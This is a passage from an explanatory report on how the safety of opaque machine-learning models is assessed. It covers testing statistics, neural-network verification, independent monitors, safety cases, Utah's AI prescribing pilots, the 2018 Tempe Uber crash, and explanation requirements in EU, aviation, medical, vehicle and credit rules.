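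Failure-free testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation's usual limit for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one per billion hours, and demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years to accumulate those hours, and in principle the count would have to restart after every retraining.

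Other evidence can reduce the road testing needed. The research organisation RAND calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduces this to 69 million miles in an example where assessors already have some confidence in the vehicles. The reduction disappears if deaths occur, and with 43 deaths on record the same method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives.

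*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) mentions high-quality development, verification against rigorous requirements, and simulated operation without failures as possible sources of the prior confidence. The first two are hard to supply for a neural network because its requirements do not lead to readable code.

The 3/n rule also assumes that encounters are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption for vehicles driving successive miles. A hundred pedestrians filmed on one sunny afternoon provide less evidence than a hundred filmed on different days. If the 30,000 encounters came from 300 drives with 100 encounters each, and results within a drive had a correlation of 0.05, a standard approximation from survey statistics would treat them as about 5,000 independent encounters. The limit would then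 rise from 1 miss in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

### When the road differs from the test

A test with no misses puts an upper limit on the miss rate only for the mix of encounters in the test. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 encounters were on rainy nights. For those nights, the limit is 3/300, or 1 miss in 100. If the manufacturer then moves the vehicle, with the same detector, to a service where half of all encounters happen on rainy nights, the overall miss rate could be as high as 1 in 200, or 50 times the original limit, without contradicting the test.

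Engineers who foresee this kind of distribution shift can test rainy nights separately, but they cannot test for a difference they haven't thought of, such as a new style of reflective clothing that confuses the network. The pneumonia network did well on thousands of new images from the first two hospital systems but ranked X-rays from a third much less accurately.

The manufacturer also needs a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the test vehicle's own detector. If the detector determines which moments are recorded as encounters, the pedestrians it misses may never be counted. One option is to have people review all the video from a random sample of drives.

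### How to prove a property of a network

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original table of advice took over two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

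Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations covers every combination of distances and speeds. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead searched for inputs that would violate a stated property. If an exhaustive search finds no such input, the property holds.

Such a search is possible because fixing which neurons are on and which are off turns the network into a weighted sum, as with the hospital's small network. Standard methods can quickly check a weighted sum over a range of inputs. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on/off combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

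A network with two neurons shows how. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, the neurons compute

a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x),

and the output is a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron on its own can reach 1, so a quick estimate puts the output between 0 and 2, which is not good enough. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If x is at least y, then b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, then a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. Together the cases cover every input, so the property holds.

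The best current verifiers estimate ranges for many neurons at once and split into cases only when the estimate is too loose. Reluplex instead repeatedly adjusted a trial input, but it also split into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

Researchers proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under the stated conditions. Another property required a network to keep advising a weak left turn or to advise "clear of conflict", but for some input it did neither, and its developers planned to retrain it. A third property failed for 35 networks, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict. How useful a proof is therefore depends on the property, which people can get wrong.

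### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. As with the explainability queries, this is a worst-case result, and verifiers have become much better on practical networks. Reluplex needed four and a half days of computing time to prove one property for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and did not settle it for four others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

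The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Network's task | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
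| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network, so the last row does not show that verifiers can now handle networks of almost any size. Many of the image properties cover only very small changes to one picture. In another set of problems, a network had to keep recognising an object in a room while the camera moved by a distance such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than a millionth of a second. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set.

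The problems closest to the pedestrian detector used a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring the network to keep detecting the same object despite small changes to the image. The vehicle's camera images contain about 700 times as many numbers as those images. Even a proof for full-size images would cover only small variations of the pictures the engineers chose, because nobody can state "detects every pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define a dangerous situation directly in those terms.

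One way to describe image inputs in meaningful terms is to attach a second network that generates the images. In a set of problems about vehicle cameras, the generator takes the distance to an obstacle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Verifiers can then check whether the model estimates the distance correctly from the image across a range of distances. The leading tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, and in 12 of them found that the distance estimate could be wrong. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they may not cover everything on a real street.

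Verifiers make mistakes too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, on a problem set built to catch false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a manufacturer should run at least two unrelated verifiers on any property its safety argument depends on.

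The hospital could use verification now if it chose the small neural network over the weighted sum. That network has 80 neurons, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network. If asthma were among its inputs, the hospital could use a verifier to check whether having asthma ever lowers the predicted risk when a patient's other measurements stay the same. The verifier would compare two copies of the network, with 160 neurons in all. This check could have exposed the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia records without anyone reading the model, if a specialist had thought to ask about asthma.

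### Limiting what a mistake can do

Some failures will remain after any amount of testing and proof, so engineers also design the surrounding system to contain them.

The manufacturer begins by stating the operating conditions. It might allow the vehicle to drive itself only in daylight, on dry roads, and below 50 kilometres per hour. This keeps the vehicle closer to its test conditions, but only if it can detect when it has left them. A light sensor can detect dusk, but it is much harder to detect that pedestrians have started to wear unfamiliar clothing.

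An independent monitor looks for the same danger by different means. For example, a radar could measure the distance to any solid object ahead without classifying it. If the object is too close, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes. With a reaction time t, braking deceleration a and speed v, the vehicle needs

v × t + v² / (2a)

metres to stop. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 19 metres. An engineer can read this rule, trace it to a requirement and prove that the code follows it, so conventional safety engineering still works for this part of the vehicle.

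How much the monitor helps depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the detector. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 pedestrian in a million.

Now suppose half of the detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as heavy spray from a lorry. The monitor then misses all of that half and 1 in 100 of the rest, so both miss

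1/10,000 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100) ≈ 1 pedestrian in 20,000.

The monitor has barely halved the risk, and making it a hundred times more reliable in ordinary conditions would hardly reduce the risk further. The manufacturer would do better to remove the shared cause, for instance by mounting the radar where spray can't reach it.

Engineers can test for shared causes by collecting the detector's misses and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches all 30 of 30 misses, then by the 3/n rule they can claim that it fails on at most 10% of the detector's misses. Collecting 30 misses from a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 takes about 300,000 encounters. Directly proving a combined failure rate of 1 in a million would take three million encounters.

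The fallback must also be safe. Braking suddenly for a plastic bag can cause a rear-end collision, which tempts developers to make the monitor less sensitive. The hospital can't simply stop, as a vehicle can, because a patient may deteriorate whether or not the score is working. Its fallback would be a simple bedside score or more frequent checks by nurses.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

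A safety case joins these pieces into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be "the vehicle brakes in time for pedestrians on dry roads in daylight". Narrower claims together support the main claim, and the evidence supports the narrower claims. A reviewer can challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that the radar and the detector fail independently.

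*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building this argument during the model's development. The stages are shown here for the pedestrian detector.

| Stage | What the manufacturer must settle | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the vehicle's safety requires of the detector | List of hazards and operating conditions |
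| Safety requirements | How well it must perform, and where | At most 1 miss in 10,000 within 40 metres |
| Data | Whether the images cover those conditions | Counts of pedestrians by age, clothing and lighting |
| Training | Why this design and training method are suitable | Record of the designs tried and their results |
| Verification | Whether the trained network meets the requirements | Tests on new images, proofs about small changes |
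| Deployment | Whether it still does so inside the vehicle | Road tests, monitor, fallback |

The stages partly restore traceability, since each requirement now leads to data and test results instead of lines of code. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, so a network can meet them even if nobody can explain it. Explanations can still be part of the evidence.

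A complete safety argument takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. The system ran in a simulator under deliberately narrow operating conditions, so a real vehicle would need far more evidence. Even a well-organized argument can still omit a hazard that nobody imagined.

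### Utah's prescribing pilots

Some evidence can only come from real use, so a regulator may let a system start under close supervision and relax that supervision as results come in. Utah began doing this in January 2026 with Doctronic, an AI service that renews existing prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines and answers some questions. For each group of medicines, doctors check the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and refers a case to a clinician when its rules require it.

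The state has added other companies, which go through similar stages. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions, but only for acne medicines applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves every prescription, and a second stage of 500, in which a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued.

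The pilots also limit the harm that mistakes can cause, in ways an engineer would recognise. No system may prescribe controlled substances. Nolla's system must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any severe harm must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, after which doctors again review everything. The state has also removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list of medicines.

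Early results for Doctronic were mixed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. So in about one request in 15, the AI would have renewed a prescription too soon in the doctor's view. The 91% agreement rate would not have met Legion's 98% standard. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement and no harm to patients. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained from the state, reports that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by September.

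The stages catch common mistakes well but can easily miss rare ones. If doctors find nothing wrong in 250 requests, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 83 by the 3/n rule. After 1,250 flawless requests, it could still be 1 in 417. Nolla's system must miss none of the cases it should refuse, but if only 20 such patients appear during a stage, even a system that misses 14% of such cases could plausibly have a perfect record. Doctors later review as little as 10% of Nolla's prescriptions each month. If five patients get a wrong prescription in a month, a random sample of that size has a 59% chance of including none of them.

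Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors who see a recommendation before deciding may go along with it, as doctors did with wrong advice about chest X-rays. A better design would have some doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer. Agreement also doesn't measure what happened to the patients. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

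The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. It asked for a suspension, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every request. This addressed the immediate worry, but not what will happen to those reassessments once doctors no longer review every request.

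### Can reliability replace explanation?

Utah relaxes supervision when the results are good enough, whether or not anyone can explain the model. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended judging opaque models by their results, comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Evidence that these drugs work justifies using them. London thinks using an opaque model is likewise justified if careful studies have confirmed its accuracy for a particular task and doctors use it only for that task.

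A convincing explanation can even be dangerous. Doctors once gave flecainide and a similar drug to survivors of heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The doctors understood this effect, but only a trial revealed that the drugs increased the risk of death. In the trial, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

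Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor may reasonably believe an opaque model's output if the process behind it is reliable, as shown by testing, a good track record and the expertise that went into it. In their view, explaining the model with a second algorithm would only raise the question of why anyone should trust the second one. They also distinguish believing an output from acting on it. A doctor may accept that a patient is at high risk and still have to ask whether the patient wants intensive care.

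The comparison with drugs implies a higher standard of evidence than its supporters sometimes realise. A drug trial assigns patients at random and counts how many recover or die. Most tests of medical models compare the models' outputs with old records, and Utah's pilots mainly compare outputs with doctors' opinions. By London's standard, a hospital should run a randomised trial of its risk score, with deaths and emergency transfers as the outcomes.

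Rare failures are the most serious problem with relying on results alone. A trial of 3,000 patients with no fatal reactions cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and the same arithmetic applies to testing models. In medicine, understanding mechanisms helps to predict rare harms. After several drugs caused rare but deadly heart rhythms, researchers found that the drugs blocked a particular channel in heart cells. Companies now test new compounds for this effect before any patient takes them. A partial explanation of a network could help in the same way. If engineers know that a detector relies on the kerb, they can predict that it may fail on roads without kerbs before anyone is hurt.

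Critics also worry about who is responsible for mistakes. If a doctor follows a reliable but opaque score and the patient dies, the doctor cannot say why the score was low. Utah handles this by putting a licensed doctor's name on every prescription and requiring companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. On paper, this settles who must answer for a mistake, though Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar cited by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Utah's approach also does not help the named doctor foresee mistakes. Holding someone responsible for errors they had no realistic chance to catch is unfair and does little to prevent more errors.

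The remaining objection is that nobody can learn from an accident they can't explain.

### What investigators found in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019.

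According to the vehicle's records, its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

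The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and when the delay ended it was too late to prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and in 17 of them the factory system avoided hitting the pedestrian.

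The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators weakly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

This investigation is good evidence for London's side in one respect. The board did not have to explain any network's weights to find faults that Uber could fix. The discarded history, the delay and the disabled brakes were ordinary design decisions. The board also assigned responsibility to people and to the company despite the opacity of the networks.

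But the investigators succeeded because they could read much of the system. They had a timed record of each classification, and they could see the rules that turned classifications into predictions and predictions into braking. If a single network had converted camera images directly into brake commands, the record would have shown only that a person was visible and the vehicle did not brake. The findings do not explain why the software kept changing its classification. That mattered less here because the vehicle could have stopped for any kind of object, but it would be the central question after a crash in which the detector registered no object.

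The Uber crash is also a reason not to rely on a good average safety record. Uber could have driven many more test miles and still learned little about this danger if few people crossed mid-block during them. A reviewer who asked how the software handled someone crossing away from a crosswalk could have found the gap in its design before the crash.

The pedestrian detector's manufacturer should therefore store the camera images, every detection with its confidence, and every decision to brake or wait. It should also keep the braking rule separate from the network. The hospital should likewise save each patient's 20 measurements, the score, the model version that produced it, and what the staff did next.

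## What law and safety standards require of opaque models

Few laws or standards ban opaque models in safety-critical use. Most require specific information for certain people, such as a nurse, a pilot, a crash investigator or a rejected loan applicant, and accept tests, monitoring and records as the main evidence of safety. None of those described here requires an explanation that is short, complete and exactly right for every possible input, so Rao's "regulatory impossibility" result does not apply to them.

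These documents differ in legal force. A law binds the people it covers from a stated date. A standard is a set of practices that a committee of experts has agreed on, and it is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. Guidance describes how a regulator expects to apply its rules. A draft may still change, though companies often follow one early because redesigning an aircraft or a medical device takes years.

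### Interpreting an output under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has the widest reach. The European Commission's *AI Act* page cites opacity as one reason for the law. If nobody can find out why a system rejected a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the rejection was unfair.

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I.

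According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider, the company that supplies the system, must give instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe.

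Interpreting an output requires less than explaining a model, because people can know what an output means without knowing what produced it. Suppose the hospital's supplier reports that 140 of 200 past patients with scores between 65% and 75% deteriorated within a day, and that the score is unreliable when an oxygen sensor slips. A nurse who sees a score of 70% then knows that about seven in ten such patients deteriorate within a day, but not which measurements raised the score or how the model combined them.

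A court might read Article 13 more strictly and find that using the output "appropriately" sometimes requires a local explanation. A warning about slipped sensors doesn't much help a nurse who can't tell whether blood oxygen affected this patient's score. The article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, which could support either reading. Courts have not ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

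According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who supervise the system to understand its relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require a heat map or any other explanation method.

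Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe notes that the right does not cover safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities.

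Explaining a decision is also easier than explaining a model. A bank could tell an applicant that a credit score was the main reason for the refusal, that missed payments had lowered the score and that an employee had confirmed the result. It would not have to describe how the model treats everyone else.

EU lawmakers postponed most of these duties in 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union published their amendments in July as *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), and they took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

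One reason for the delay was a lack of detailed standards. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official detail on how much transparency is enough.

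It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the original law, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering duties in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027.

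### Separate explanations for pilots and engineers

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles. Regulators must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write detailed rules under existing aviation and vehicle laws.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has done the most to specify who needs what kind of explanation. Its 2024 guidance, the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for people who use a system in flight or in a control tower. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators.

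Pilots, engineers and investigators use explanations for different purposes. Pilots need to anticipate what a system will do and understand its actions in time to respond, so details of its inner workings could distract them. Engineers can spend weeks looking for errors, bias and conditions in which the model performs badly. Investigators need to reconstruct what happened before an accident.

The guidance sets nine objectives for everyone except the end users. A company seeking approval should identify who needs explanations, work out what each group needs and document the methods it will use. The system should attach a confidence level to its outputs and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within stated limits. The company should also provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

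A company can meet most of these objectives with a network that nobody can fully explain. The hardest is to document explanation methods that meet each group's needs. EASA gives saliency maps and local approximations as examples for image networks, but a company would still have to test whether they were faithful to its own network.

EASA's guidance treats explainability as impractical without learning assurance, which is systematic evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well on new data. EASA also accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. It does not bar such networks, but it may limit how critical their functions can be.

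The guidance on recording would give investigators evidence like that from the Tempe crash. Recording should start no later than the AI system does, and the data should be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its users. The operator can also use the data routinely to monitor whether its crews use the system safely, and the manufacturer can use it to check whether the inputs have drifted from those the system was designed for.

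None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, describing them as specifications that respond to the AI Act and could later extend to other areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular kinds of aviation.

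EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, covering operations where the human user is remote or absent. With no pilot to read an explanation, safety would depend more on monitoring and on what engineers had learned beforehand.

According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 policy document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and this assumption does not readily extend to AI. The FAA holds the designer responsible for showing that a system is safe and plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, but it does not conclude that AI systems are unacceptable.

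The FAA also wants separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The distinction matters because tests of a fixed network remain valid as long as its operating conditions don't change, while a network that keeps learning could lose the behaviour engineers tested. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still reports uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence, though its research ended in September 2024.

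The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, which has drafted guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft and called it a process standard, meaning it covers how a company develops and checks a system. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Once published, the standard would bind manufacturers only if regulators adopted it or a contract required it.

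### Medical devices

US law gives developers of some medical software a reason to prefer a readable model. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions can fall outside device regulation. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A weighted sum could meet this condition if the screen showed how much each measurement added, but the condition would be much harder to meet with an opaque network.

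The exemption may not apply to the hospital in our example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally treated software that raises alarms about urgent, life-threatening conditions as a medical device, so a deterioration score could need the agency's authorisation even if it is easy to understand.

A medical device can be authorised even if its model is opaque. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data, its performance in different groups of patients and its limitations. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that two industry groups objected to a one-size-fits-all approach that focuses on complex AI and does not address simpler systems. Their objection has some force, because manufacturers have less reason to choose a score with only 20 weights if it needs as much paperwork as a deep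 network.

Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers planned changes to a model. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will modify the model, how it will test each modification and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It has to test each new version to show that it is safe, but doesn't have to explain what changed inside the model.

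### Road vehicles and industrial machinery

Vehicle rules mostly concern what the vehicle does. UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars, and its tests include a dummy pedestrian crossing the road at 5 kilometres per hour. The car passes if it brakes as required, whatever kind of model detected the dummy. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires the vehicle to record events such as the system's activation and its requests for the driver to take over. Both regulations have legal force in the EU and in other countries that apply them.

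A few tests with dummies cannot show that a detector misses only 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A broader draft regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, therefore combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification that helps manufacturers build the part of the safety argument that concerns AI. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release, and it does not bar neural networks.

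The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, marks AI as "not recommended" at the three highest of its four safety levels, but only for correcting faults while a system is running. A developer who uses AI for this purpose anyway should document the reasons. The larger obstacle is that the standard's methods are designed for software with requirements that engineers can trace to code.

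ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses that obstacle by sorting AI technology according to how well engineers can assess it. Some AI fits existing safety standards, some needs additional methods, and some has no known adequate methods. The hospital's weighted sum probably fits existing standards, while the pedestrian detector needs additional methods, and adequate ones may not be known. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes ways to meet different people's needs for explanation. Both documents are guidance for developers and do not determine whether a system is lawful.

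### Reasons for decisions about individuals

The strongest duties to explain apply to decisions about individuals, especially about credit. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too weak. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that right requires.

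The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see it and decide how much to disclose.

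The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual example, which a company can check by rerunning the model. A company using an opaque model can therefore comply even if no one understands the model's weights.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

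The two duties can lead to different explanations. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has low debts and at least a year in the same job, and an applicant fails both conditions. A US notice could accurately list both reasons, but the applicant might pay off the debts, apply again and be surprised by a second refusal. A counterfactual would show that both conditions had to be met.

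In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons for denying credit even when they use complex algorithms, so a lender that cannot identify those reasons cannot lawfully use the model. The circular was only guidance, and its authority is now weak because the bureau has turned away from regulating through guidance and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders must give reasons regardless of the circular, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it.

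Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, focuses on the institution rather than the applicant. Its Guideline E-23, finalised in September 2025, applies to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. It will require them to rate the risk of each model, including AI models, and match their validation, monitoring and approval to that rating. Opaque models are allowed, but their opacity can justify closer checks.

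### Requirements by sector

| Sector | Main documents and status in December 2026 | What to explain, and to whom | Other evidence | Are opaque models barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | How to interpret outputs, to deployers and supervisors | Accuracy, risk management, logs | No |
| Decisions about people in the EU | AI Act, Article 86: law, start date unclear. Data protection law: in force | The AI's role and the decision's main elements, or the procedure applied, to the person affected | Does not replace the explanation | No |
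| Aviation, EU | Concept paper: guidance. Rules: draft | Actions and outputs, to crews; the model and its outputs, to engineers, certifiers and investigators | Learning assurance, monitoring, recordings | No, but possible limits on critical functions |
| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap: policy. SAE and EUROCAE standard: draft in 2025, publication planned for June 2026 | No settled requirement for AI | Assurance from the designer | No |
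| Medical devices, US | Cures Act: law. Guidance on AI devices: draft issued in 2025. Guidance on planned changes: final | The basis for recommendations, to clinicians, if the software is to be exempt | Tests, performance by patient group | No, but they may lose the exemption |
| Road vehicles | UN Regulations 152 and 157: law. Automated driving: draft approved by working party in January. ISO/PAS 8800: voluntary specification | The safety argument, to the approval authority | Track and road tests, monitoring, records | No |
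| Industrial safety systems | IEC 61508: standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 6254: guidance | Design and its justification, to assessors | Tests, independent safeguards | No general ban |
| Consumer credit, US | Regulation B: law. 2022 circular: guidance with little remaining authority | Specific principal reasons, to the applicant | Does not replace the reasons | Only if the lender cannot give accurate reasons |
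| Banks and insurers, Canada | Guideline E-23: final, applies from May 2027 | How the model works and its limits, to internal reviewers and the regulator | Validation, monitoring | No |

### The hospital score and the pedestrian detector

In the EU, the hospital score would probably be high-risk as a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 would apply from August 2028. The supplier could use either the weighted sum or the small neural network, but either way it would have to report the score's accuracy and known weaknesses, and nurses would have to be able to override the score.

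A patient on the ward would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers only the uses in Annex III. If the hospital used the same score to decide which emergency patients to see first, the right could apply. A patient who had waited too long could then ask what part the score played. The hospital could read the main reasons from the patient's record if it used the weighted sum, or, if it used the network, rerun the model with different measurements to see which changes would have moved the patient up the queue.

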